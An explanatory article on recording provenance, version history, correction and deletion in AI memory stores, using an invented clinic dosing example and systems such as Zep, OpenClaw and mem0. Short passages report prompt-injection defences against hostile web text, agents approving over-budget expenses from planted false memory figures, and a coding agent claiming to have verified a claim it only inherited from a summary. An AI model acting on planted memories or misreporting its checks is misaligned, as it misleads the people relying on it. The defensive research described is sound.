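# Provenance and version lineage in AI knowledge stores: recording, auditing, correcting and deleting what a system has learned

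## What provenance and version lineage are, and where AI systems keep knowledge

Provenance is the record of where a piece of stored knowledge came from and how it was derived from those sources. Version lineage is the record of which version of a piece of knowledge replaced which, and when. AI systems need both because they now keep much of what people tell them. They keep it in two kinds of knowledge store, external memory and the model's weights. External memory consists of records outside the model, such as documents, saved messages and notes, which software fetches and shows to the model when it answers. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that jointly produce its answers.

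Anyone who runs an AI system will eventually have to explain an answer, fix a wrong fact or carry out an erasure request, which data protection law entitles people to make. How hard these tasks are depends on where the knowledge is stored and what the system recorded about it at the time.

### Two different questions

In this invented example, a clinic runs an assistant that keeps notes on patients. On 3 March a patient writes that she takes 20 mg of a drug a day (message m1). On 10 June she writes that she has taken 10 mg a day since 1 June (m2). On 12 June a pharmacy record arrives giving the dose as 10 mg (m3). On 30 June the assistant writes a summary (s) from all three, and later uses s to write an entry (p) in the patient's profile.

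Suppose p gives the dose as 10 mg and a nurse wants to know whether to rely on it. Provenance shows where the figure came from, which is the summary and, through it, two messages and a pharmacy record. Version lineage shows what the figure replaced, which is the 20 mg dose the patient reported in March. The two records are not interchangeable. The June message replaced the March one but was not derived from it. The profile entry was derived from the summary but did not replace it, and the assistant still uses both.

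Version lineage also needs two dates. The new dose took effect on 1 June (its valid time), but the system stored it on 10 June (its recorded time). If asked on 5 June, the assistant would have answered 20 mg, which matched the system's file at the time but was no longer the patient's correct dose. An auditor can see this only if the record has both dates.

Existing systems often record provenance or version lineage but not both. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, list versions and provenance as separate properties in a comparison of memory designs. By their account, the Differentiable Neural Computer, a neural network with a bank of memory slots, has versions but no provenance, while a system named MaRS has provenance but no versions. Only their own design has every property on the list. When a new fact updates an old one, their system writes a "supersedes"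 link on the new record and a "superseded by" link on the old, then moves the old record to an archive. This process, called supersession, marks a fact as replaced without erasing it, whereas a system that overwrites facts can report only the current value.

Memory formats have the same gap. *MemShift* (2026) examined Portable Memory, MIF and memorywire. All three carry provenance, but none records which versions of the underlying definitions a derived item depended on. Only MIF can record the version of a source document, in an optional field, and it has no rule for what should happen once that version is out of date.

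*PACMI* (2026) keeps both kinds of link in one graph. It labels a record "superseded" when newer evidence has replaced its value, and "needs verification" when something it depended on has changed. If the clinic's assistant had built a reminder schedule in April using the 20 mg figure, the June message would supersede m1. The schedule would need verification because it was based on a dose that no longer applied, even though nothing had replaced the schedule itself.

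Database researchers use "lineage" as another word for provenance, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses it more narrowly, for the path data took through a system, and reserves "provenance" for a wider record that also covers ownership, custody and rights. "Version lineage", as defined above, means only the record of replacements.

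### How many places hold one fact

An external memory holds source records and derived memories. Source records, such as messages, documents and the results of tool calls, come from outside the system. The system writes derived memories itself, including summaries, extracted facts, profile entries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. During retrieval, software computes an embedding of the question, finds the stored items with the closest embeddings, and puts their text into the model's prompt.

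*Forget the Lineage*, by Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), follows one fact through such a system. A user tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact containing the code, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. Deleting the message leaves the code in all three, and perhaps also in the search index, in database pages that the software has freed but not overwritten, and in last night's backup. In their test on recorded conversations, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns. They also planted 35 secrets, and the model copied 14 of them exactly into a derived memory. Deletion can also create a copy, as it did in the version they examined of mem0, an open-source memory layer, which wrote a deleted memory's old text into its history table.

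AI systems also store copies of their answers. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an insurer's assistant whose reply to one question is stored in several places by the end of the day. The session and the conversation history each keep a copy, and the log keeps one along with the passages the reply was based on. A semantic cache, which reuses old answers for nearly identical questions, keeps another for the next employee who asks. If the insurer trains models on its own interactions, the exchange may also end up in the weights. The cache is easy to overlook, and it can keep serving an answer after someone has erased the document it came from.

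Consumer chatbots have the same layers. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini can all save past conversations, and that ChatGPT and Copilot can also save preferences and other facts about the user. In one of the paper's tests, a user removed a fact from Copilot's "Saved memories" and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot agreed but later referred to the fact, because the chat history still contained it.

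For the clinic, the dose could sit in any of these places:

| Place | What it would hold | How an operator finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | m1, m2 and m3 as received | Record identifier |
| Summaries, facts, profile | s and p | Record identifier, plus links to sources if the system kept them |
| Search index | An embedding of each text above | Key that points back to the text |
| Caches and logs | Past answers about the dose, with the passages behind them | Request identifier, if the log kept one |
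| Backups and freed database pages | Older copies of everything above | Backup date, or a scan of the files |
| Weights | Nothing, unless someone trained on these records | No address |

The index belongs on the list even where it holds no readable text. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that attackers can recover the approximate content of a text from its embedding alone, so access controls on the text do not protect the embedding.

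### Records have addresses and training examples do not

The last row of the table differs from the rest because training does not give each example an address. In the other rows, an operator can use a record's address, such as a row number or a key, to list, replace or remove the record. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly for each batch of examples so that the model predicts those examples better. Each example therefore leaves a small change spread over a great many weights, which other examples also adjust. If the clinic trained a model on its messages, no separate part of the resulting file would contain m1.

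*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on AI agents with lasting state, makes the same distinction: an operator can delete a row from a store but cannot delete a fact from a weight matrix in the same way. Zahn and Chana explain that deletion from separate records means removing an object, while deletion from weights is an approximate procedure that may leave residue. Tracing knowledge in separate records means following links, whereas tracing it in weights produces only an estimate made after the fact.

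An address is only the minimum, though. Ding and colleagues note that an operator can edit a vector index at a given key but cannot restore the index to its state on an earlier date. An append-only log, which adds entries and never changes them, can be replayed to any date, but removing old entries breaks its provenance. A knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, can record that one fact replaced another, but it rarely records who authorised the change. Storage formats don't keep these histories automatically, so someone has to decide to keep them.

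In ordinary use, the two kinds of store are separate. Ohrimenko points out that a chatbot's weights do not change during a conversation. The software stores the messages separately and includes them in the model's context, the text it reads before answering. A message that reaches the clinic today gets into the weights only if someone later trains on it. Some experimental systems separate the two less clearly. TMEM, which Ding and colleagues describe, writes what it learns during a task into a small add-on set of weights, which at least confines a bad update to the add-on. Ding and colleagues found no system of this type that could trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and undo that update without replaying the whole training history.

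### From database queries to W3C PROV

The theory of provenance developed around databases, where a query with exact rules produces the result from the source. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance that people had conflated. Why-provenance identifies the source data that influenced the existence of a result, while where-provenance identifies the locations from which the result's values came.

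Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain the difference between why-provenance and where-provenance with the example of a travel portal. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. The answer includes BayTours, which runs boat tours to Santa Cruz and Monterey. An earlier method, from Cui and others, would collect the agency's row and both tour rows into one set. Why-provenance is more exact and gives two sets, one with the agency's row and the Santa Cruz tour, and the other with the agency's row and the Monterey tour. Either set is enough to put BayTours in the answer, so it would still appear if the portal dropped one of the tours. Where-provenance identifies where a value was copied from, which for the phone number is the phone column of the agency's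 row.

The clinic's summary has the same structure, but the exactness does not carry over. If s gives the current dose as 10 mg, either m2 or m3 alone would support that figure. Cheney and colleagues describe two ways to get provenance: carrying extra notes along as the query runs, or working it out later from the source data, the output and the query. The second way depends on rules that someone can reason about. A language model does not follow such a query when it writes a summary, which is a good reason to record the sources at the time.

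*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, later provided a shared vocabulary. PROV has three core types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a message. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is broader than "AI agent". In PROV's terms, m1, m2, m3, s and p are entities, the writing of the summary on 30 June is an activity, and the patient, the pharmacy and the assistant are agents. The activity "used" the three source records, and s "was generated by" the activity and "was derived from" the records.

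PROV treats use and derivation as separate claims. A painter may mix a colour and never apply it to the canvas, and the painting would then not normally count as derived from that paint. Likewise, the assistant had m1 in view when it wrote s, but the old dose may not have affected the text. The standard leaves it to whoever keeps the record to decide when a derivation exists.

PROV also covers replacement only partially. A "revision" in PROV is a kind of derivation in which the new version keeps substantial content from the original. That fits a second draft of a report but not m2, which the patient wrote afresh. PROV can separately mark an entity as invalidated, meaning it was destroyed or has expired, but it has no relation that simply means "replaced by".

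Developers still build on the standard. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends it to workflows that AI agents steer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, keeps PROV's relations for using, generating and deriving, and gives "invalidate" and "update" a stronger meaning than PROV does. It also adds "support" and "contradict". PROV does not directly express these two relations because they depend on comparing what two records claim; for example, a log of who produced what would not show that m3 confirms m2.

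### The clinic's derivation graph and four tasks

A derivation graph links each derived memory to the records the system made it from. The clinic's graph has five points, with arrows from the source records m1, m2 and m3 to s, and from s to p. A different type of link between m1 and m2 marks the March dose as superseded. The closure of a record is that record and everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. For example, the closure of m2 is m2, s and p, and the closure of s is s and p.

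To trace an answer of 10 mg, the clinic follows the graph's arrows backwards from p through s to the messages and the pharmacy record. To correct the dose, it makes 10 mg the current value, keeps 20 mg as the value that held until June, and makes sure s and p agree. To delete m2 at the patient's request, it has to deal with the whole closure, along with the embeddings, cached answers and backups that hold parts of it.

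The remaining task is to check that the deletion worked. Asking the assistant for the dose will not settle this, because the pharmacy record lies outside the closure of m2 and the assistant could still correctly answer 10 mg after a perfect deletion. Ameur and colleagues say that no storage scheme can remove information that other sources also carry.

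## Recording the sources of a memory when it is written

The clinic's assistant has to save the links from m1, m2 and m3 to the summary s when it writes s, because the finished text won't show which records it came from. A model that summarises three records writes new sentences, which usually don't match any of the records word for word.

Zep (2026), a company that makes memory software for AI agents, gives the example of a model that writes "Patient has a penicillin allergy" after reading a hospital record, a lab report and an intake chat with the patient. A doctor would give an allergy in the hospital record more weight than a passing remark in the chat, but the sentence is the same whichever source it came from. Zep's founder, Chalef (2026), adds in *Citation Needed* that having clinical documents among the inputs does not show that this fact came from them.

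Searching for a memory's source after the memory has been written is unreliable. A text search fails because the wording has changed, and comparing embeddings gives only a guess. A complete log of the model's prompts would be enough to rebuild the links between memories and their sources, and Ameur and colleagues used such a log to compare ways of recording those links. But the log is also recorded when the memories are written, and it adds another copy of everything a user may later ask the operator to erase.

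OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026) describes what happens when memories are saved without links to their sources. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that keeps its memory in text files. Its code had access to the identifier of the current session (one conversation) at every write, but recorded it only in file paths, line prefixes and headings. A background process called dreaming uses a model to merge notes from many sessions. After one round of dreaming, no program could reliably match a memory to the sessions it came from.

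### What to record, and in how much detail

The first choice is how much source material each link should cover. OpenClaw links each memory entry to whole sessions. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, a request to forget one participant therefore removes entries derived from anything in that person's sessions, including what other people said.

Zep links each fact to "episodes", which are single messages, pieces of documents or data records. Its summaries have coarser links. Zep's *Episode metadata projection* explains that the summary of a conversation thread is linked to every message in the thread, so anyone checking one sentence of the summary may have to read the whole thread.

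*Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) records sources for each fact. A model extracts single facts from each round of a conversation, and a separate step attaches the round's source details and image identifiers to each one. When the system later describes how something changed, it stores each value next to the fact that supports it. In the clinic example, the system would store "20 mg" with a link to m1 and "10 mg" with a link to m2.

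Links could even connect individual sentences to their sources, which would help with tracing answers. But each sentence would have to be matched to its source, and the matches can be wrong.

The next choice is which fields to keep. Ding and colleagues define provenance by three things: the source, the timestamp and the transformation that produced the item. Infantado and Leroux (2026), in *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, give a longer list in an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal and not a standard. Each provenance record has:

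- an identifier of its own
- a reference to the source, and references to evidence
- the actor responsible, and the activity that generated the item
- the time of observation and the time of recording
- the item it was transformed from, if any
- the source's own confidence in what it reported
- optionally, a signature or other integrity check

For s, the clinic would list m1, m2 and m3 as the sources, the assistant as the actor, summarising as the activity and 30 June as the time of recording. For the profile entry p, it would list s as the item p was transformed from.

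The draft records the source's confidence separately from the system's later assessment of the claim. For example, a patient may be sure of a dose that a reviewer doubts, and a single score would not show that they disagree. The draft also treats provenance as part of the stored state, so any change to it creates a new version and nobody can remove it without leaving a record.

### Program code keeps the record

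Program code should fill in these fields, because a model can misreport them and a hostile web page could try to make it do so. OpenClaw's plan has the rule that "the model never carries provenance". OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes how code gives each piece of indexed text a trust label with one of four origins: the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system itself. The code stores the label in database columns that the model cannot write to, so a web page containing the words "the owner approved this" stays untrusted. If the code cannot determine the origin, it never labels the text as the owner's.

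The model still influences OpenClaw's links between entries. During dreaming, it returns the new text, a label for what it did ("added", "merged" or "superseded") and a list of the earlier entries involved. Code then copies the source sessions of those entries to the new one. If the model read ten entries and listed two, the other eight would not be linked, even if a phrase from one of them appeared in the new text. Tang and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. Its code checks that the facts a model cites exist, which catches invented references but not citations of the wrong fact.

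When two entries merge, the new entry should keep all the sources of both. In Zep's example, a store holds facts about "J. Smith" and "John Smith", who are later found to be the same person. If the software kept only one entry's links, some facts would lose the path back to their source. A single source field is enough when a program copies one value from one place, but a fact written by a model may draw on several sources and gain more with every merge.

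OpenClaw carries sources forward when it replaces an entry, as well as when it merges entries. A model writes the replacement with the old entry in its prompt, so the old entry is part of the new one's provenance as well as its version lineage.

### The sound rule and the attributed rule

A derived memory's parents are the records it was made from directly. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules for listing them. Under the sound rule, the parents are everything in the prompt when the model wrote the memory: the new messages, the earlier messages shown for context and every memory that retrieval added. Under the attributed rule, the parents are only the items that seem to have contributed. In their experiments, these were the three items in the prompt whose embeddings were closest to that of the new memory.

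If the clinic's assistant had ten other messages in its prompt when it wrote s, then s would have thirteen parents under the sound rule and three under the attributed rule, probably m1, m2 and m3. In the main experiment, a derived memory had 24.8 parents on average under the sound rule.

The shorter list is easier to read, and deleting one source affects fewer memories. But a model can copy a detail from an item that the attribution step did not select. This happened in the experiment when the model included a planted secret in a longer summary. After deletion, the topics of three of the 35 secrets were still readable under the attributed rule. None were readable under the sound rule, but it erased far more memories.

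### The context-confinement lemma

Ameur and colleagues justify the sound rule with a short proof. They treat the model as a function W(c, θ, ω), where c is its context (everything in the prompt), θ is its weights and ω is the randomness used to generate text. They assume that the source records are statistically independent and that the system follows the sound rule. They then prove that, for any source record m, everything outside the closure of m is independent of the content of m.

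The proof goes through the records in the order in which they entered the store:

1. Every source record other than m is independent of m by assumption.
2. Take a derived memory d outside the closure of m. None of its parents can be in the closure, because then d would be in it too.
3. By the sound rule, the context for d consists of exactly the content of its parents. These are older than d, so the earlier steps have already shown that they do not depend on m.
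4. The text of d depends only on that context, the weights and the randomness, so it does not depend on m either.

Suppose the assistant also wrote a note about parking when the prompt contained only one message, also about parking. By the lemma, that note cannot contain anything from m2. Under the attributed rule, step 3 of the argument fails because the context may have included items that are not on the list.

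The lemma has three limits: the weights may already contain the information, other source records may contain it, and someone may have copied it out of the system before the request to forget it. The second limit matters at the clinic, where m2 and m3 record the same prescription and so are not independent.

The proof also assumes that the list of parents is fixed. In a system that fills the prompt by similarity search, the content of m can affect which other memories are selected, even when m itself is not. The selection could then reveal a little information about m, which the lemma does not cover.

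The rule also depends on the recording code having access to the whole prompt. Ameur and colleagues note that a tool that reads memory by another route would bypass it.

### Provenance polynomials

A list of parents does not show how the sources combine. Either m2 or m3 alone supports the clinic's 10 mg figure, but a statement that the pharmacy record agrees with the patient depends on both.

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) expresses this difference for database queries by writing provenance as a polynomial, with a variable for each source record. Addition connects alternatives, and occurs when a query combines tables or merges identical rows. Multiplication connects sources that a result needed together, and occurs when a query joins a row of one table with a row of another.

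To see what depends on a source, set its variable to zero. Adding zero changes nothing and multiplying by zero gives zero, so a result disappears only when no complete alternative remains. For the clinic:

| Statement | Provenance | Without m1 | Without m2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is 10 mg | m2 + m3 | m2 + m3 (stays) | m3 (stays) |
| The pharmacy record agrees with the patient | m2·m3 | m2·m3 (stays) | 0 (goes) |
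| The dose fell from 20 mg to 10 mg | m1·m2 + m1·m3 | 0 (goes) | m1·m3 (stays) |

Green and colleagues show why a list of sources is not enough. In their example, two query results depend on the same two rows, x and y, so a list would give the same sources for both. The first result has provenance 2x² + xy, meaning that the query can produce it in three ways, two that use x twice and one that uses both x and y. The second has provenance 2y² + xy. If y turns out to be wrong, the first result can still be derived from x alone, with provenance 2x², but the second's provenance becomes zero because every way of producing it uses y.

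The choice of arithmetic follows from how databases run queries. Database software often rewrites a query into an equivalent one that runs faster, for example by changing the order of joins. Green and colleagues proved that a standard set of these rewriting rules holds for annotated data exactly when the annotations obey the laws of a commutative semiring, which are the laws of addition and multiplication without subtraction or division. The provenance therefore stays the same when the software rewrites a query using these rules.

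The same polynomial can also be used to work out the effect of a deletion or to compute a confidence score. In *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, Tannen (2017) gives an example in which one zoologist lists the animals that cats eat, another lists those animals' colours, and a query pairs cats with the colours. The pair "cat, gray" follows from either the mouse or the rat, while "cat, red" follows only from the mouse. Setting the mouse's colour entries to zero therefore removes "cat, red" but keeps "cat, gray". To get a confidence score, Tannen multiplies the scores of sources used together and takes the highest among alternatives. "Cat, gray" scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8, through the rat), and "cat, red" scores 0.09.

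Green and colleagues developed the method for a data-sharing system, where they wanted to decide which data to trust and carry deletions through to results. *Data Flow Control* (2026) reports that provenance polynomials are widely adopted for ordinary queries but have no universally accepted form for some other operations, such as difference, which keeps the rows of one table that are absent from another. The clinic's question about the current dose needs such an operation, because a dose is current only if no later record replaces it. The expression m2 + m3 covers the evidence for 10 mg but not the absence of a newer message.

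### Why text written by a model gets no plus sign

A plus sign means that the result would have been the same without one of the sources. The rules of a database query guarantee this, but a model's prompt does not. The sound rule can record only that m1, m2 and m3 were in the prompt together, which makes the provenance of s the product m1·m2·m3. If any of the three becomes zero, s and p also become zero.

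This applies even though m3, the pharmacy record, supports a dose of 10 mg on its own, because the text of s may contain more than the dose. Suppose s reads "10 mg a day since 1 June", and the start date came only from m2. If the clinic deleted m2 but kept s because m3 supports the dose, it would keep a detail from the deleted message.

The clinic can still keep the dose by having the model write a new summary from m1 and m3 alone. This summary has the provenance m1·m3, and the lemma applies to it. An operator could also write m2 + m3 as the provenance of a fact that code copied separately from each record, because then nobody has to guess how a model used them.

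### How Zep, OpenClaw and mem0 record sources

Zep stores knowledge as a graph. It keeps an exact copy of each input, called an episode. A model extracts entities from the episodes, such as a patient or a drug, and the facts that connect them. While building the graph, code links each fact to the episodes it came from. If a later episode repeats or contradicts the fact, the code links that episode to it too.

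Zep's *Deleting data from the graph* explains that the software removes a fact only when no other episode is linked to it. In a provenance polynomial, a plus sign would join these episodes. This rule keeps facts that other episodes support, but by the argument above, their wording may still draw on the deleted source.

Putting repetitions and contradictions in one list can also leave a fact in the store after the episode that stated it is deleted. At the clinic, the fact "20 mg" would be linked to m1, which stated it, and to m2, which ended it. If the software follows its documentation literally, deleting m1 would leave the fact in place because m2 is still linked to it. Marking each episode in the list as supporting or contradicting the fact would avoid this.

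Zep also passes labels from episodes to facts, so an application can search for facts from verified sources. According to its article, the application can require either one verified source or all of them. One report of any kind should be enough for an allergy warning, but every source should be verified for consent to a procedure. The product documentation describes only the first option, in which a search result matches when at least one episode meets the conditions. An application that needs every source verified would have to check the full list of sources itself.

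Zep reports that it cut the model costs of building graphs by 40% in six months and that its own models extract facts more faithfully than frontier models. The article gives no test data for either claim.

Chalef argues that file-based memory makes provenance harder to track, because an agent can edit lines in a file without leaving a clear record of which sources justified the edit. OpenClaw keeps its memory in files and addresses this problem by putting a hidden marker beside each entry that dreaming adds. The marker points to database rows that hold the entry's key, the agent, the source session, the origin class and the time of observation.

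According to OpenClaw's documentation, handwritten notes, direct edits by the agent and entries from before the tracking began may have no source rows. For direct edits, OpenClaw keeps a record for the whole file, so an operator can see that the file needs review but not which lines to check. An entry without provenance can still appear in answers, and the missing links matter only when someone tries to trace or delete it. These descriptions all come from OpenClaw itself, and the plan sets out a test with a live agent but gives no results.

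mem0 has no link of this kind by default, so Ameur and colleagues added one in about 140 lines of code. Their wrapper stores each incoming message as a source record and opens a list of parents. Every memory that mem0 retrieves during that call goes on the list. So do the last ten messages, but only if mem0 calls the model, since that is when it shows them. Any memory that mem0 then adds or updates receives the whole list as its parents.

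The sound rule is easy to apply because the hook needs no access to the inside of the model. However, the lists of parents can get long. Because mem0 includes the last ten messages in its prompt, a memory about parking could have a message about a drug dose as a parent. The paper's remedy is to have the model write memories from short windows of about four messages. The tests used open models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the code and logs have been published.

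| | Zep | OpenClaw | mem0 with the added hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source unit | Message, piece of a document or data record | Session | Message |
| Recorded as sources of a memory | Episodes that stated, repeated or contradicted it | Sessions behind the entries the model listed | Everything in the prompt |
| Main gap | One list for support and contradiction | Direct edits, handwritten notes and older entries | Tools that read memory by another route |

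### How summaries lose their sources or multiply them

Without such links, summaries most often fail by turning what someone said into a plain fact. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found this in mem0 and in LangMem, a similar library. Both rewrote casual hearsay as confident, dated facts and left out who had said it. When GPT-4o mini wrote the memories, mem0 removed the doubt from four of five test phrasings.

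*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) presents a benchmark for this failure. It distinguishes three outcomes for a claim that should not count as a user's own fact or decision: the system drops the claim, keeps it with its limited source or uncertainty, or "upgrades" it to an unqualified fact. If a patient wrote "my neighbour thinks 5 mg would be enough", an upgraded memory might read "Patient takes 5 mg". The benchmark counts a case as an upgrade if any copy of the claim is upgraded, even if another copy still attributes it to the neighbour.

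Keeping the source in a memory's wording may not stop an agent from acting on a false figure. *Manufactured Confidence* also tested agents that approved expenses using a stored figure that overstated the remaining budget. The agents approved every over-budget request on every model tested, whether the figure stood alone, was introduced with "a user states" or carried a forged "system of record" label. Wording that expressed doubt reduced wrong approvals on some models.

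This is a reason to let code act on the recorded source before the text reaches a model. OpenClaw's *Provenance* describes a gate that removes entries of untrusted origin before the dreaming prompt is built. It does not claim that the gate stops every attempt to plant false memories.

An agent can also mistake a claim in a summary for something it verified itself. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) studied coding agents whose long sessions a model had summarised to save space. One agent wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that only the summariser had made. Agents using a different method, which labelled statements separately from verified facts, more often marked inherited claims as needing a check.

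The opposite failure makes one source look like several. If m2, s and p all give the dose as 10 mg, a nurse who finds all three might think three independent records agree. Following the links back shows that s and p add no evidence of their own, which leaves m2 and m3. Repeated recall can inflate the count further if the system saves a remembered fact as new each time it comes up. OpenClaw marks text that came from memory and never extracts it again. When several old sessions contain the same claim, its backfill process keeps them all as sources but doesn't count the repetition as extra evidence.

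Two separate source records may still have the same origin. If a pharmacy clerk had copied the dose from the patient's message, m2 and m3 would still look like independent reports, because the clinic's links go back only to when each record arrived. The clinic could detect the copying only if the pharmacy's record included its own source.

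## Correcting a fact while keeping its earlier versions

Overwriting a fact destroys the record of what the system had stored when it acted. Suppose the clinic's assistant reminded the patient on 5 June to take 20 mg, and in July someone asks why. If the June report had overwritten the old dose, the file would contain only 10 mg and the reminder would look like the assistant's mistake. The March message might survive, but it would show only what the patient wrote, not what the file contained on 5 June.

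Supersession keeps that record. It also keeps text that someone may later ask the clinic to erase, which is a problem for deletion.

### Five steps for a correction

In an external memory, an operator can correct a fact as follows:

1. Find the current version of the fact.
2. Write the new value as a separate record, with its own sources and dates.
3. Link the two records by supersession, so that each points to the other.
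4. Take the old record out of normal retrieval but keep it available for audits.
5. Find the derived memories that relied on the old value and revise them.

Correcting a fact in a model's weights takes other methods.

The first step is difficult because software has to recognize when two differently worded statements concern the same thing. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system, StateGraph, that sorts each matched pair of statements into one of seven classes: consistent, duplicate, update, explicit conflict, implicit invalidation, temporary exception or uncertain. If a patient reports taking 5 mg for three days during an illness, that is a temporary exception, and her usual dose should stay on file.

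The reason for a change also matters. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, distinguish three cases and warn against always preferring the newest record. If the patient's dose fell from 20 mg to 10 mg on 1 June, 20 mg was true until then. If she mistyped the dose in March and had always taken 10 mg, 20 mg was never true, although the clinic's file contained it. If she takes 20 mg on weekdays and 10 mg at weekends, both doses are current and each record needs to state when it applies.

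The fourth step is necessary because the old and new versions of a fact usually have similar embeddings, so a search for the dose would find both. As *PACMI* points out, a stale memory can still be highly relevant to a question. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) solves this with two search indexes. One holds only the versions labelled as current, and the other holds every version. An update moves the label to the new version, so ordinary searches no longer find the old one.

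### Valid time and recorded time

A store that keeps both valid time and recorded time is called bitemporal. Database researchers usually call recorded time "transaction time". The clinic's store would need three rows for the dose:

| Row | Dose | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 mg | 3 March | open | 3 March | 10 June |
| B | 20 mg | 3 March | 1 June | 10 June | open |
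| C | 10 mg | 1 June | open | 10 June | open |

Each period includes its first date but not its last. On 3 March the store recorded row A, with no end date. When message m2 arrived on 10 June, the store closed row A and wrote rows B and C. The pharmacy record of 12 June added a source to row C but changed no dates.

A single query with two dates can then answer both questions about 5 June. An open date is stored as NULL, the database term for an empty value:

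```
SELECT dose FROM doses
WHERE valid_from <= :true_on
  AND (valid_until IS NULL OR valid_until > :true_on)
  AND recorded_from <= :known_on
  AND (recorded_until IS NULL OR recorded_until > :known_on)
```

A query with "true_on" set to 5 June and "known_on" set to today returns what was true on 5 June, as far as the clinic now knows, which is row C, 10 mg. A query with both dates set to 5 June returns what the store held on that day, which is row A, 20 mg, and this explains the reminder.

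Row B records what the clinic now believes about April. Without it, a query for that belief would return nothing, because row A is closed and row C starts in June. If the patient had mistyped in March, there would be no row B, and row C would be valid from 3 March. The store would still show that it held 20 mg on 5 June.

Niksarli and Baheti use almost the same query, but as they describe it, an update closes the old version's recorded time and writes only one new version, so there is no row B. Their agent's search tool compensates by filtering on valid time alone. That filter would find the April dose, but for 5 June it would match both 20 mg and 10 mg, because the update didn't end the old version's valid time.

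Niksarli and Baheti tested the store on 60 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long synthetic conversations. For ten questions about facts that had changed, ordinary search and dated search each found eight answers. The new value was still current on the date of each question, so the test did not check whether the store could find an earlier version. On eight questions about time, dated search found three answers and ordinary search found five. They attribute this gap to the software collecting the 100 closest matches from the full history before discarding those with the wrong dates, but a difference of two questions is too small to show that dated search is worse.

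Contracts raise the same problem, since an amendment can take effect before anyone files it. Bakkali and Merimi (2026), in *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity*, found no document-processing method that combines lasting memory, a record of both when a fact took effect and when it was stored, page layout, links to exact passages and controlled deletion.

### Truth maintenance and belief revision

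The fifth step, revising whatever relied on the old value, goes back to Jon Doyle's 1979 work on truth maintenance. A truth maintenance system stores the reasons for each belief. When an assumption fails, the system withdraws the beliefs left without a valid reason. It keeps those beliefs and their reasons on record so that it can restore a belief if its support returns. These early systems received the links between beliefs explicitly, as Wang and colleagues point out, but software that manages an agent's memory often has to infer them from conversation.

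In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson used logic to set out rules that any rational change of belief should satisfy. Their theory is known as AGM, after their initials, and *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* summarises its rules. After a revision, the agent holds the new belief. If the new belief is consistent with the old ones, the agent keeps them all and adds only what follows from the old and new beliefs together. The agent can accept any consistent belief, and how that belief is worded makes no difference. The guiding idea is minimal change, so message m2 should change the patient's dose but not her penicillin allergy.

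But AGM is a poor guide to record-keeping. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey, explains that the theory treats derived beliefs like any others and has no way to mark provenance. AGM also assumes that the agent fully accepts each new input, so it gives the clinic no reason to trust a pharmacy record over a neighbour's guess. The original rules also don't specify how a series of revisions should depend on what came before.

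Later theorists separated belief revision, in which an agent learns more about an unchanged world, from belief update, in which the world has changed. Correcting a mistyped dose is a revision, and recording a new prescription is an update. In a bitemporal store, the corrected dose keeps the original valid dates, while the new prescription starts a new valid period.

### Time stamps in Graphiti, movable tags in Kumiho

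Graphiti, the open-source software that builds Zep's graph, stores four timestamps with each fact (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025, *Zep*). Two record when the fact was true, and two record when the system created the fact and when it marked the fact as expired. When a new fact arrives, a model compares it with related facts already in the graph. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, Graphiti ends the old fact's valid period when the new fact's begins. According to *Zep*, the old fact stays in the graph.

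For the clinic, Graphiti would keep one 20 mg record, valid from 3 March to 1 June, created on 3 March and expired on 10 June. This takes less space than rows A and B, but an auditor using the query above to find what the store held on 5 June would miss the record, because its valid time ends on 1 June, even though the software added that end date only on 10 June. The auditor would have to search by the created and expired times alone to find the 20 mg record.

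*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a system that stores each item in memory as a series of revisions that nobody can change. Movable tags show which revision is current. To correct the dose, the agent writes a new revision, adds a "Supersedes" link to the old one and moves the "current" tag. Normal search covers only tagged revisions.

Kumiho records every move of a tag, so it can report which revision was current on 5 June. An operator can undo a mistaken correction by moving the tag back, and the history records that move too. The tags show only when the system recorded a change. Park's formal model has no separate valid time (the period when a fact is true in the world), so the date the new dose began would have to go in the revision's content.

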